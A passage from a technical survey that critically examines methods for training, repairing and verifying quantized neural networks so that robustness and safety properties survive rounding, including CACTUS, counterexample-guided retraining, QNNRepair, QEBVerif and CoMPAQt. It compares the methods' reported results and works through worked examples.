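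Xu, Shi and colleagues did not apply this to quantization, where it would work only if the permitted changes were about as small as real rounding errors. For a neuron with 100 inputs equal to 1 and 8-bit weights between −1 and 1, rounding moves each weight by at most 0.0039, so the weighted sum can shift by up to 0.39 in either direction. With the η = 0.25 that CACTUS uses, it could shift by up to 25.

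### The size of η

For weights between −1 and 1, an η of 0.25 is 64 times the largest 8-bit rounding error. The theorem would cover rounding in steps of 0.5, which leaves only five possible weight values.

Wu, Xia and Wang argue against using one fixed limit η for all layers, because typical weights differ in size from layer to layer. Multiplying the weights of one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 also leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but makes a fixed η ten times smaller relative to the first layer's weights and ten times larger relative to the second's. Wu et al. instead limited the total change in each layer to 0.5% or 1% of the size of that layer's weights, both measured by the Euclidean norm. Eight-bit rounding causes a similar relative change, about 0.4% if the weights are spread evenly over their range and about 0.9% if a typical weight is a quarter of the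 largest.

Xu and Singh train CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network whose first fully connected layer has 32,768 inputs on CIFAR-10. If those inputs average 0.1, moving every weight of a neuron by 0.25 in the same direction shifts its weighted sum by about 819. A classifier could hardly remain accurate after a shift that large. Either the code scales η to the weights, which Xu and Singh do not mention in the preprint, or the gradient search does not come close to finding the worst case.

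The next table shows how η affects clean / certified accuracy (in per cent) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Here fp16 means 16-bit floating point and int8 means 8-bit integers.

| η | Full precision | fp16 | int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.47 / 36.27 | 45.17 / 28.45 | 42.36 / 16.72 |
| 0.25 | 51.27 / 32.65 | 48.16 / 31.89 | 49.38 / 28.81 |
| 0.5 | 50.87 / 28.50 | 48.24 / 28.14 | 46.29 / 27.86 |
| 1 | 21.25 / 15.42 | 20.45 / 16.72 | 19.66 / 15.89 |

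A larger η makes the network less sensitive to rounding but lowers its full-precision accuracy. At η = 0.5, certified accuracy drops by less than one point from full precision to int8, but at η = 1 the network is useless in every format. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a similar pattern in adversarial training. Small weight changes improved robustness, while large ones reduced it because the network had to use capacity to resist them.

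The first row is hard to reconcile with the idea that Δ* stands in for rounding. Eight-bit rounding changes each weight by less than 0.1 unless a layer's weights span a range of more than 51, so the exact worst case at η = 0.1 should already cover it. Yet int8 rounding lowers this network's certified accuracy by almost 20 points. This suggests that the gradient search misses much of the worst case, or that the accuracy losses have some cause other than the size of the weight changes. The drop doesn't contradict the theorem, because the worst-case loss may have stayed high throughout training.

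Xu and Singh chose η = 0.25 from these results. The η = 0.25 row is identical to the figures in their main comparison, so they appear to have tuned η on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues found this practice to be common in certified training.

### CACTUS, QA-IBP and SABR on the same architecture

For the main comparison, Xu and Singh trained CNN7 with all three methods and certified the resulting networks with α,β-CROWN. SABR trains on small boxes around adversarial inputs and does not account for compression, so its networks are rounded after training. The figures are averages over three runs, again given as clean / certified accuracy in per cent.

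| Dataset, radius | Format | QA-IBP | SABR | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Full precision | 99.02 / 98.34 | 99.23 / 98.22 | 99.15 / 98.16 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | fp16 | – | 96.14 / 81.12 | 98.89 / 97.33 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | int8 | 99.12 / 95.21 | 93.45 / 56.14 | 98.45 / 95.62 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Full precision | 97.25 / 92.13 | 98.75 / 93.40 | 98.14 / 92.89 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | fp16 | – | 96.24 / 74.28 | 97.98 / 92.55 |
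| MNIST, 0.3 | int8 | 95.67 / 91.24 | 88.25 / 15.23 | 96.07 / 92.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Full precision | 71.25 / 58.26 | 79.21 / 62.83 | 75.78 / 60.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | fp16 | – | 67.18 / 31.25 | 74.65 / 58.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | int8 | 64.47 / 56.90 | 68.28 / 17.86 | 71.24 / 58.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Full precision | 36.78 / 22.53 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 51.27 / 32.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | fp16 | – | 45.35 / 12.11 | 48.16 / 31.89 |
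| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | int8 | 32.57 / 20.75 | 42.18 / 1.12 | 49.38 / 28.81 |

With int8, CACTUS has the highest certified accuracy in all four settings. Its advantage is greatest on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where its certified accuracy is 28.81%, compared with 20.75% for QA-IBP and 1.12% for SABR. Xu and Singh report gains over the baselines in this setting of 7.2 points in clean accuracy and 8.06 in certified accuracy, but the first is relative to SABR and the second to QA-IBP. The gain in clean accuracy over QA-IBP is 16.8 points.

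In the other three settings, CACTUS's certified accuracy is only 0.4 to 1.4 points higher than QA-IBP's. Standard deviations are available only for the pruning experiments on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where they are about one point for certified accuracy, so these differences may be due to chance.

The QA-IBP column is also a reproduction, which Xu and Singh describe as "best-effort" and based on the original settings. It cannot have used the original schedule of 5 million steps with 512 images each. Completing that schedule in the reported training time of 312 minutes would have required processing about 137,000 images per second, while SABR processed about 280 per second on the same architecture. The missing steps may or may not have improved QA-IBP's results, but *CTBENCH* showed how easily undertuned baselines can make a new certified-training method look better than it is.

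### The unexplained collapse of SABR

SABR's accuracy drops surprisingly far at fp16. A 16-bit float keeps 11 significant binary digits, so rounding normally changes a weight by at most 0.05%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this change supposedly lowers SABR's clean accuracy by 12 points and halves its certified accuracy. The much coarser int8 format gives slightly higher clean accuracy than fp16. The preprint does not explain either result.

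Problems in the verifier, such as running it in 16-bit arithmetic, could lower certified accuracy but not clean accuracy. A faulty conversion of the batch-normalization values could lower both. The full-precision row may also come from different networks than the rounded results. Six of its eight SABR figures match to two decimal places those that Müller and colleagues published in 2022, and the other two differ by at most 0.03. Averages over three new training runs would be very unlikely to agree so closely. If the full-precision figures are the published ones and the rounded networks are new, part of the apparent rounding loss comes from differences between training runs.

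SABR does not collapse in the appendix's experiments. With a ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, it keeps a certified accuracy of 41.23% at int8 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, more than twice its result with CNN7. On Tiny ImageNet at 4/255, int8 quantization lowers SABR's certified accuracy only from 18.67% to 16.45%. CACTUS scores 3.55 points higher than SABR in the first test and 0.89 points higher in the second. These gains seem a more realistic estimate of what CACTUS adds than the 28 points in the main comparison. Giacobbe and colleagues' digit classifier also lost little robustness at eight bits, though at a much smaller radius.

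Some of the pruning figures also need checking. One appendix table lists 51.65 / 34.52 as SABR's full-precision result, but the main pruning table lists the same pair for a network with half its weights removed. In a test of extreme pruning, four of CACTUS's six gains in certified accuracy are exactly 2.78 points.

### Pruning and quantization together

Xu and Singh also trained a network using both a pruned copy of it and a copy with perturbed weights. The table compares this network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with networks trained for only one kind of compression.

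| Tested as | Trained for pruning | Trained for quantization | Trained for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 51.97 / 34.76 | 51.27 / 32.65 | 50.11 / 31.87 |
| 70% pruned | 51.94 / 32.46 | 45.62 / 27.94 | 48.63 / 31.20 |
| int8 | 38.16 / 21.64 | 49.16 / 28.81 | 42.62 / 27.51 |

Training for both pruning and quantization lowers certified accuracy by at most 1.3 points compared with a network trained only for the kind of compression being tested. Clean accuracy at int8 falls more, by 6.5 points. The table has no results for a network that is both pruned and quantized, although a developer short of memory would probably want to do both.

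The network trained only for pruning, with no weight perturbation, reaches a certified accuracy of 21.64% at int8, compared with 1.12% for SABR. Either training on pruned copies also protects against rounding, or SABR's figure is misleadingly low.

### What the int8 certificate covers

The appendix defines quantization only for weights. Its formula divides a weight by the scale, rounds and clamps the result, and converts it back to a real number. The theorem also concerns only weights, and there is no description of rounded activations. The int8 network in the comparison is therefore most likely a real-valued network whose weights lie on an 8-bit grid.

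The choice of verifier supports this reading. According to MathWorks, α,β-CROWN's branch-and-bound method is complete for networks whose only nonlinearities are piecewise linear, such as ReLU. Splitting on the sign of a ReLU's input doesn't capture rounding, which jumps from one integer to the next. The documentation of auto_LiRPA, which implements the verifier's bounds, does not list integer arithmetic among its features. Verifying rounded activations would have required an extension, and Xu and Singh do not mention one.

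The four-bit neuron from the first section shows how much this leaves out. In real arithmetic it outputs 0.468. Rounding only the weights, to 0.6 and −0.4, gives

0.6 · 0.83 − 0.4 · 0.26 + 0.05 = 0.444

while the full integer computation gives 0.40. About two thirds of the total error comes from rounding the inputs and the output, which a weights-only certificate ignores. The errors are smaller at eight bits, but they still occur in every layer. The 28.81% would then apply to a device that stores 8-bit weights and computes with them in floating point (ignoring the rounding of floating-point arithmetic itself), but not to a microcontroller that computes in integers.

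A weights-only test would also put QA-IBP at a disadvantage. QA-IBP gives up some accuracy to keep its bounds tight when activations are rounded and clamped, and the test would not measure that benefit. If the reproduction also leaves activations unclamped, its gradient would not vanish as it did in Lechner and colleagues' larger networks, which could explain why it works on CIFAR-10 at all.

Checking a CACTUS network in exact integer arithmetic would be difficult. The integer-programming tool in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* handles PyTorch, which Xu and Singh used, but it struggled with 670,000 parameters. On CIFAR-10, the first fully connected layer of CNN7 alone has 16.8 million weights. QA-IBP's integer intervals are fast enough for a network of this size, but it is unknown how many images they would certify, because CACTUS does not train the network to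 keep those intervals inside the integer range.

### One set of weights or one exact format

The main practical advantage of CACTUS is that a developer can train once and choose the format later. In the comparison, the same weights had a certified accuracy of 31.89% at fp16 and 28.81% at int8 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Training for quantization took 365 minutes, compared with 296 for SABR and 312 for QA-IBP, so it takes less time than training separately for two formats. Each format still needs its own verification, and the evidence for flexibility is limited to these two formats. Four-bit networks would be a harder test because their rounding errors are about 17 times larger than at eight bits for the same range of weights.

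An inexact training loss lowers accuracy. CACTUS tries to protect the network against every combination of weight changes up to η, although the int8 version of a given network differs from the original by only one such combination. Raising η from 0.1 to 0.25 lowered full-precision certified accuracy from 36.27% to 32.65%. A developer who already knows which chip will run the network can avoid this excess protection by modelling the chip's exact arithmetic, which also covers the activations.

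The two approaches could be combined, because the set C can contain any compressed copy, including actual 8-bit and 4-bit copies. The straight-through estimator would supply the gradients, and QA-IBP's integer intervals would supply the certified loss of each copy. Training would then represent both formats exactly, but it would need an extra set of bounds for each. Xu and Singh do not compare their weight perturbation with real rounded copies, so it is unclear whether the perturbation is a better training signal or only more convenient.

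## Retraining on counterexamples from a verifier

QA-IBP and CACTUS change the loss to favor networks that can be verified. A developer can instead keep the ordinary loss and change the training data. After training, a complete verifier searches for an input that violates the property. If it finds one, the developer adds that input to the data with a corrected output, along with some similar examples, and trains again. This repeats until the verifier proves that no violation exists. Computer scientists call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) and first used it to generate programs.

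### Correcting a counterexample

Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), illustrate the loop with a network that computes

N(x) = 2 − ReLU(2x + 8) + 5 · ReLU(−3x − 7)

The rule is that the output must not be positive when x ≤ 0. The solver finds the counterexample x = −3, where the output is 10. Solving a small optimization problem then gives 0, the output closest to 10 that satisfies the rule, so the pair (−3, 0) is added to the training data.

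With several outputs, the closest correction may change more than one of them. Suppose output 2 must be the lowest, but it is 0.5 while output 5 is 0.3 and all others are higher. Moving both to 0.4 gives a squared distance of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and lowering output 2 alone to 0.3 gives 0.2² = 0.04, so the closest correction also raises output 5.

Corrected outputs lie exactly on the boundary of what the rule allows, so a network that fits them with a small error can still violate the rule. Zavatteri and colleagues also sample random points around each corrected example and keep those that satisfy the rule, some of which lie well inside the boundary.

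### A robot that must not mop near children

The data are people's ratings of how appropriate eight tasks are for a household robot in 11,050 situations. The first rule requires mopping the floor to have the lowest score whenever a child is within 0.6 metres. The second requires that mopping with a person within 0.6 metres never score higher than mopping in any situation with an animal that close.

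In each round, the commercial solver Gurobi returned up to 50 counterexamples. Including 20 samples around each one, a round could add 1,050 pairs for the first rule and 2,100 for the second. Training then restarted from new random weights. Zavatteri and colleagues tried five architectures, with 54 to 100 hidden neurons, each at three learning rates. All 15 runs for each rule ended with a proof.

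| | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 16–65 | 2–136 |
| Total time | 14 minutes–2.5 hours | 43 seconds–14.3 hours |
| Pairs added | 4,763–20,826 | 14–118,480 |
| Test loss before | 0.059–0.066 | 0.059–0.063 |
| Test loss after | 0.061–0.067 | 0.066–0.161 |

Training took most of the time in all but one run. For the second rule, 12 runs finished within 11 rounds with a loss of at most 0.078. The other three took 62, 97 and 136 rounds and ended with losses between 0.105 and 0.161. In the longest run, the added pairs outnumbered the 8,840 original training examples by 13 to 1, which probably explains why the network fitted the human ratings so badly.

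Zavatteri and colleagues conclude that the first rule has little effect on the loss, but the networks may have similar losses because many of them are nearly constant. Twelve of the 15 final networks have a loss of 0.066 or 0.067, whatever their architecture. A network that ignores its input and always outputs the average ratings would also have the same loss in every architecture. It would satisfy the second rule too, because its score for mopping never changes. In one run for that rule, the loop added only 14 pairs, and the next network passed with a loss of 0.066. Those 14 pairs are very unlikely to have taught the rule, so the random restart may have produced a nearly constant network. The paper does not give the loss of a constant network, which would test this explanation.

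None of these networks is quantized. The solver's formula treats weights and activations as real numbers, so the proofs don't cover an integer version.

### Forty collision-avoidance networks

Muraro's master's thesis at the same university in Padua, *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, applied the loop to HorizontalCAS, an open-source system inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu. It has 40 networks, each with 248 hidden neurons and three inputs: the distance, bearing and heading of the other aircraft. The networks replace a large table of recommended manoeuvres, and here the system chooses the manoeuvre with the highest score.

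Muraro trained each network for 1,000 passes over its data, then used Marabou to check it. Each violated rule gave one counterexample per round, and he made ten training examples from it by slightly varying the corrected scores. All ten had the same input, so they covered only one situation. Retraining continued from the current weights for a single pass, and each round took a few seconds.

| Rule | Networks retrained | Mean rounds | Accuracy lost (points) |
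|---|---|---|---|
| Near, from the left: strong right | 39 of 40 | 11.1 | 0.87 |
| Directly ahead: not "clear of conflict" | 0 of 40 | – | – |
| Far away, on the left: "clear of conflict" | 14 of 40 | 3.3 | 1.03 |
| Nearby, after weak right: strong left | 8 of 8 | 44.4 | 2.02 |
| Far away, ahead: "clear of conflict" | 40 of 40 | 6.7 | 1.18 |
| Near, from the right: strong left | 5 of 40 | 13.0 | 0.43 |
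| Far away, on the right: "clear of conflict" | 15 of 40 | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| Nearby, after weak left: strong right | 8 of 8 | 45.1 | 1.31 |
| The six rules for all networks together | 40 of 40 | 13.9 | 1.29 |

The thesis text understates the accuracy losses by a factor of 100. It gives the first as 0.0087 percentage points, but its tables list accuracy as a fraction, so the loss is 0.87 points. The two rules that took about 45 rounds contradict the advice in the original table, so the new examples had to override the old ones.

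Some networks lost far more accuracy than average. One fell from 93.62% to 84.55% when Muraro enforced the rule for distant aircraft ahead, yet the same network kept 92.33% when he enforced six rules that included this one. The loop stops at the first network that passes verification, even if the last round of training happened to lower its accuracy. Training for longer and choosing the most accurate network that passes might avoid such losses.

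The proofs also cover less than the rules' descriptions suggest. The first rule applies only to headings in a band about 0.3 degrees wide, starting at 180 degrees, where the stated range of headings ends. Small regions like this are easier to correct with a few examples than the wide regions of ACAS Xu's φ2.

Muraro's networks are not quantized either, although low-bit weights would clearly suit a system meant to run on old aircraft computers. Each network has about 11,600 parameters, and all 40 take up about 2 MB, or four bytes per parameter.

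### QNNRepair corrects tests, not regions

*QNNRepair* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2023) runs a floating-point network and a quantized version with eight-bit weights on the same set of images. An image counts as a failing test if the two networks predict different classes.

To locate the fault, the method records whether each neuron is on in one network and off in the other. A neuron is suspicious if this happens often on failing tests and rarely on passing ones. Song and colleagues score suspicion with seven formulas borrowed from software debugging. One, Tarantula, divides the rate on failing tests by the sum of both rates. A neuron whose state differs on 80% of failing tests and 10% of passing ones scores 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

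Gurobi then looks for the smallest weight changes that make a suspicious neuron agree with its floating-point counterpart. If that neuron should be on for an image with inputs x_i, the problem is

minimise M, subject to Σ (w_i + δ_i) x_i > 0 and |δ_i| ≤ M for every i

As printed, the constraints do not require the new weights to be integers. Suppose the weights are 1 and −2 and the inputs are 3 and 2, so the sum is −1. Changing the weights to 1.21 and −1.79 makes the sum slightly positive, but rounding them gives 1 and −2 again. The constraints also leave out images on which the neuron already agreed, so a correction can undo that agreement.

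The next table gives accuracy in per cent. The first four networks use CIFAR-10, and MobileNetV2 uses ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

| Network | Floating point | Eight-bit weights | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv3 | 66.48 | 66.20 | 66.46 |
| Conv5 | 72.90 | 72.64 | 72.58 |
| VGGNet | 78.67 | 78.57 | 79.29 |
| ResNet-18 | 79.32 | 79.16 | 79.20 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.80 | 65.86 | 70.77 |

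Only MobileNetV2 had lost much accuracy before repair, and it recovered about five points. But correcting the ten most suspicious neurons gave 70.77%, and correcting ten random ones gave 70.75%, so locating the fault contributed very little there. Repairs can also lower accuracy. Correcting one neuron in VGGNet's last layer gave the best result in its row, but correcting five lowered accuracy to 69.04%. For a layer of 512 neurons, the solver needed nine hours and found no solution for about 9% of them.

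QNNRepair never calls a verifier, so even a repaired network that passes every test may fail on an image one brightness level away from a test image. A newer experiment, in Urban's (2026) *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?*, also evaluates its repair on test images and not with a verifier. Rounding a small CIFAR-10 network to four bits lowered its test accuracy from 81.4% to 60.4%. The language model Claude Opus 5.5, given the weights as text, proposed new integer weights that raised it to 77.95%, a much larger recovery than QNNRepair's.

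### Whether the loop ends

Boetius, Leue and Sutter, in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, show that the loop can run forever even when the model has a single parameter. Their model outputs θ − x, and the output must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, so θ has to be at least 1. Each round sets θ to the smallest value that corrects the counterexamples found so far. If the verifier returns 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on towards 1/2, θ takes the same values and never gets past 1/2. A verifier that returned the worst violation, x = 1, would end the loop after one correction.

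*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* proves that alternating between verification and retraining eventually ends for linear models and single ReLU neurons, provided the safety property is linear and the verifier always returns a counterexample that violates it the most. Whether the process always ends for whole networks with a bounded input region is an open question. In the paper's experiments, using the worst counterexamples reduced the number of retraining rounds, but repair finished sooner on most of the MNIST and ACAS Xu networks when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample it found. On MNIST, it was faster still to search for counterexamples with a gradient attack and call the verifier only when the attack failed.

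Integer inputs rule out endless sequences of new counterexamples. If x in the example can take only 256 values, each new counterexample must be at least one step above the last, so the loop ends after at most 255 corrections. For any integer network, if each retrained network handles all earlier counterexamples correctly, no counterexample can recur, so there are at most as many corrections as possible inputs.

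This limit is useless for images, because even a radius of one level permits an astronomical number of variants. With few inputs, the limit is small enough that the loop doesn't need a verifier. An integer version of HorizontalCAS might have three eight-bit inputs, which allow only 16.8 million combinations, and a computer could run the network on all of them.

Ordinary training also doesn't meet the condition that old corrections persist. Suppose a network computes y = w·x + b, and y must stay between 0 and 3 for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. With w = 2 and b = 0, the input 3 gives 6. Lowering b to −3 corrects this, but then the input 0 gives −3. Raising b back to 0 corrects that but restores the first violation. The loop can alternate forever, although w = 1 and b = 0 would keep y in range for all four inputs.

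Keeping both counterexamples in the training data makes such cycles less likely, but training minimises average error, so the network may still get some examples wrong. In the robot data, three quarters of the original examples covered by the first rule violate it, and the procedure adds new pairs without removing the violating examples.

Zavatteri and colleagues argue from learning theory that their loop should end with high probability, because a finite number of examples is enough to learn a suitable function. This does not seem to follow, since such results guarantee a small error on most inputs, while the verifier rejects a network for a single violation. In a follow-up, *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks: Initial Results and Open Research Lines*, they name the number of rounds as the most important bottleneck. They also describe an earlier method that finds weights correcting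 all known counterexamples at once, as the finite limit requires. That method changes only the last layer because of the computation involved.

### One point or a whole region

The model θ − x also shows why a counterexample is less informative than a bound. At the counterexample x = 1/6, the loss falls to zero once θ reaches 1/6, so training stops raising θ. Interval bounds over the whole region give a lowest output of θ − 1. A loss on this bound keeps raising θ until it reaches 1, at which point the rule is proved.

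*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) analyses a related stall, in which the training loss is already zero, so gradient steps no longer change the network. Its remedy is to require in training the margin that the verifier needs for a proof. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on ACAS Xu, training with bounds also worked better than training on a verifier's counterexamples.

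Counterexamples are real violations, whereas a loose bound can penalize a network that is already safe and reduce its accuracy. In an integer network, a counterexample may still provide a gradient where QA-IBP's bounds have reached the clamp. A developer could therefore train on bounds first and use counterexamples for the violations that remain.

### The missing loop for integer networks

Recent work on retraining with counterexamples mostly concerns real-valued controllers and their stability certificates. *Hyperlyve* (2026) keeps all counterexamples from earlier rounds, adds new sample points each round, and uses a complete verifier to decide when to stop. Counterexamples can remain after such training, and *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) handles them by shrinking the region for which it claims stability.

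*Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) trains networks with low-precision arithmetic. It models chips on which adding 1 to an eight-bit value of 127 gives −128 instead of leaving it at 127. To prevent this wraparound, the method scales down the activations after each layer, which reduces the share that overflows from more than 11% to less than 0.012%. But the paper measures this reduction on test data, without a verifier or counterexamples.

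No one appears to have published this kind of loop for multi-bit integer networks in 2025 or 2026. The nearest precedent is Jia and Rinard's work, which trained binarized networks on solver counterexamples but stopped after a fixed number of epochs instead of continuing until the solver found none.

Building such a loop would require changing the retraining step as well as replacing Marabou with an integer verifier. A single pass of retraining, as in Muraro's loop, might not move any stored weight far enough to change its rounded value. The integer network would then be unchanged, and the verifier could return the same counterexample. Retraining would have to continue until the integer network gives the right output on that counterexample, and the loop would have to recheck all earlier counterexamples before each call to the verifier. These checks need only forward passes, so they would take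 little time compared with verification.

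## Choosing bit-widths with a verifier

A developer whose full-precision network already has the required properties may not need to retrain it. They can instead round its weights and use a verifier to determine how many bits each layer needs to preserve those properties.

### The margin argument

Suppose a verifier has proved that the right class leads a rival class by at least 0.8 for every input in some region. Suppose a second analysis has proved that quantization changes each of the two scores by at most 0.3 on those inputs. In the worst case, the right class loses 0.3 and the rival gains 0.3, which still leaves a lead of 0.2. The quantized network therefore never prefers the rival in that region. In general, the property carries over if

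m > e_y + e_i

where m is the proved margin, and e_y and e_i are the proved limits on the errors of the right class y and the rival i. Robustness requires this for every rival.

If the errors can reach 0.5 each, their sum can reach 1.0 and the argument is inconclusive. The lead would become negative only if both errors came close to their limits, in opposite directions, on an input with almost the smallest margin, and there may be no such input. A closer analysis could still prove the property. For example, if quantization always raises both scores by between 0.1 and 0.5, the lead shrinks by at most 0.4 and the property holds.

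This approach lets developers use the mature verifiers for real-valued networks. They can compute the error limits, then use the verifier to prove a lead of more than 0.6 instead of more than 0. One margin proof also covers every bit-width whose errors are small enough. But the approach cannot prove properties that hold only after quantization, which Giacobbe and colleagues found in a few cases.

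### Following the error through the layers

The obvious way to bound the error is to compute output intervals for both networks and subtract one from the other. This usually gives a very wide result, because it allows for the two networks receiving different inputs. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, instead compute an interval for the difference between the networks at every neuron. For a weight w that rounds to w̃, the error in a neuron's sum is

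w̃ · (error of the input) + (w̃ − w) · (real-valued input)

added up over all inputs, plus the error in the bias and at most half a step for rounding the result.

In one of their examples, a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and its weights and hidden values round to multiples of 0.25. The first hidden neuron's weights, 1.2 and −0.2, become 1.25 and −0.25. Its inputs lie in [0.4, 0.8] and [0.2, 0.6]. The integer format scales them slightly differently, which changes the first by between −0.05 and −0.025 and the second by between −0.0375 and −0.0125. The lowest possible error in the neuron's sum is

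1.25·(−0.05) − 0.25·(−0.0125) + 0.05·0.4 − 0.05·0.6 − 0.125 = −0.194

and the highest is 0.133. After the output layer, the error lies in [−0.245, 0.118]. Subtracting separate output intervals would give about [−0.354, 0.330], which is almost twice as wide. The region contains only 49 integer inputs, and running both networks on all of them gives errors between −0.152 and 0.002. Following the difference therefore helps a lot, but the bound is still more than twice as wide as it needs to be.

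A more precise version of QEBVerif expresses the bounds as linear functions of the network's inputs. If the bounds are still too wide to prove that the error stays within a given limit, the tool encodes both networks as one integer program, which makes the method complete. The tests covered networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons. The next table shows the average width of the error interval for the predicted class on MNIST, at a radius of three brightness levels. The first three numeric columns come from the more precise version, without the integer program.

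| Hidden layers | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits, separate intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 3.14 | 1.46 | 1.02 | 7.95 |
| 2 of 100 | 7.11 | 3.11 | 2.14 | 24.58 |
| 3 of 100 | 14.90 | 5.33 | 3.48 | 55.42 |
| 2 of 512 | 11.11 | 3.99 | 2.39 | 32.43 |
| 4 of 1,024 | 50.30 | 12.67 | 6.20 | 226.1 |

If a rival's score has the same error interval, quantization can reduce the lead by up to the full width of that interval. The largest network would therefore need a proved margin of about 6 at eight bits. More bits might not help much. Going from six bits to eight makes the rounding step four times finer, but the intervals narrow by only 30% to 51%. The remaining width probably comes mostly from looseness in the analysis rather than from rounding.

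The size of the input region matters even more. On one ACAS Xu network at eight bits, the average width was 0.01 at a radius of 3/256 and 58.73 at 19/256. The layer-by-layer analysis proved 24 of 25 error limits, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.4, at the smaller radius and five at the larger.

Using QEBVerif for the margin argument takes some extra work. For classifiers, Zhang and colleagues check only the predicted class's score, but the argument also needs a limit for each rival class. The layer-by-layer analysis produces these limits in the same pass, while the integer program would have to run again for every rival. Zhang and colleagues' model also leaves the output scores unrounded, so a device that rounds them adds up to half a step of error to each. *Parallel Verification for delta-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) splits this kind of proof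 across parallel processes to reduce the running time.

### Zonotopes for rounding and clamping

The zonotope method of Debbas and colleagues encloses the rounding and clamping of a neuron in a single sloping strip, because treating the two operations separately would add slack twice. The strip is the neuron's sum plus or minus half a unit when the sum stays within the integer range, but it has a gentler slope and is usually thicker if the sum can exceed that range. A second version, the constrained zonotope, cuts off the parts of the strip that no output can reach, which requires solving a linear program for each bound.

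The tests covered ten ACAS Xu networks at six, eight and ten bits, around one input point. The table gives the average width of the error interval over all five outputs, with the more precise version of QEBVerif for comparison.

| Radius (out of 256) | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
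| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Plain zonotopes took 2 milliseconds on average, compared with 382 for constrained zonotopes and 564 for QEBVerif, so they are suitable for screening many candidate bit-widths. But the bounds from all three methods are wide compared with the error limits of 0.05 to 0.4 in QEBVerif's ACAS Xu tests.

One reason may be that the zonotopes of the two networks share no variables. Even if the quantized network were identical to the original, the method would give an error as wide as the variation in both outputs combined. This fits the result at a radius of 19, where the zonotope bounds differ by less than 0.3% between six bits and ten. Debbas and colleagues tried sharing the input variables between the two networks, but this made almost no difference on average. The cause is therefore more likely to be the slack added separately at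 each neuron.

### Checking confidence while the network runs

Error limits over a region do not apply to inputs outside it. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) instead considers every possible input. Its tool, CoMPAQt, computes an upper bound on how confident the quantized network can be when its class differs from the original network's. Whenever the quantized network is more confident than this bound, its class is guaranteed to match the original's.

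In their example, a small network has two classes. For the input (0.7, 0), the original scores are 0 and 0.01, so the second class wins. The four-bit version rounds 0.7 up to 11/15, which gives scores of about 0.067 and 0.01, so the first class wins. For the input (0.8, 0), rounding leaves the input unchanged, and both versions choose the first class, with quantized scores of about 0.133 and 0.01. If confidence means the top score's lead, the quantized network's confidence is 0.057 for (0.7, 0) and 0.123 for (0.8, 0). If 0.057 is the highest confidence on any mismatched input, the device could trust the answer for (0.8, 0) but would have to check the answer for (0.7, 0).

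To check an answer, the device can run versions of the network with more and more bits until one is certain to match the original. This guarantees the same class as the original on every input. In tests on MNIST, ACAS Xu and two tabular datasets, the method reduced computation by a factor of 3.8 compared with the original network. Ordinary quantized networks reduced it by a further factor of 1.4, but did not always match the original. However, the device has to store several networks, including high-precision ones.

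A second mechanism uses only a group of low-bit networks and warns the user when none is certain to match the original network's output. It agreed with the original on 99.994% of test inputs and reduced computation by a factor of 4.1. In simulated flights with ACAS Xu, CoMPAQt reproduced the original network's paths, while the ordinary quantized networks deviated from them by 65.83 miles.

A system that always returns the original network's class inherits every proved property that depends only on the class, such as robustness, along with the original's mistakes. CoMPAQt's model rounds weights and activations but keeps biases unrounded and sums each neuron's inputs in real arithmetic, so its guarantee wouldn't automatically hold on a microcontroller that computes only in integers.

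### Searching with counterexamples

A developer can use an error bound to check whether a particular choice of bit-widths is safe, but a network with six layers and seven possible widths per layer has 117,649 combinations. *CEG4N* (2022) searches them with a loop like the one for retraining on counterexamples. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far, proposes a width for each layer. A verifier then checks whether the quantized network is equivalent to the original on the chosen inputs. If it finds a counterexample, later candidates must also agree with the original on that input.

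This loop has an advantage over retraining because the number of bit-width combinations is finite. A rejected combination disagrees with the original network on its own counterexample, so the search never has to consider it again. The search must eventually find a combination that passes or run out.

CEG4N runs its check on C code generated for the original and quantized networks, which brings the proof closer to the software on the device. But the result depends heavily on the verifier, and the tools that Manino and colleagues tested on neural-network code were often wrong. Equivalence can also be a stricter requirement than safety. If the original network misclassifies an input, a quantized network that corrects the mistake fails the check.

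### Preserving one property

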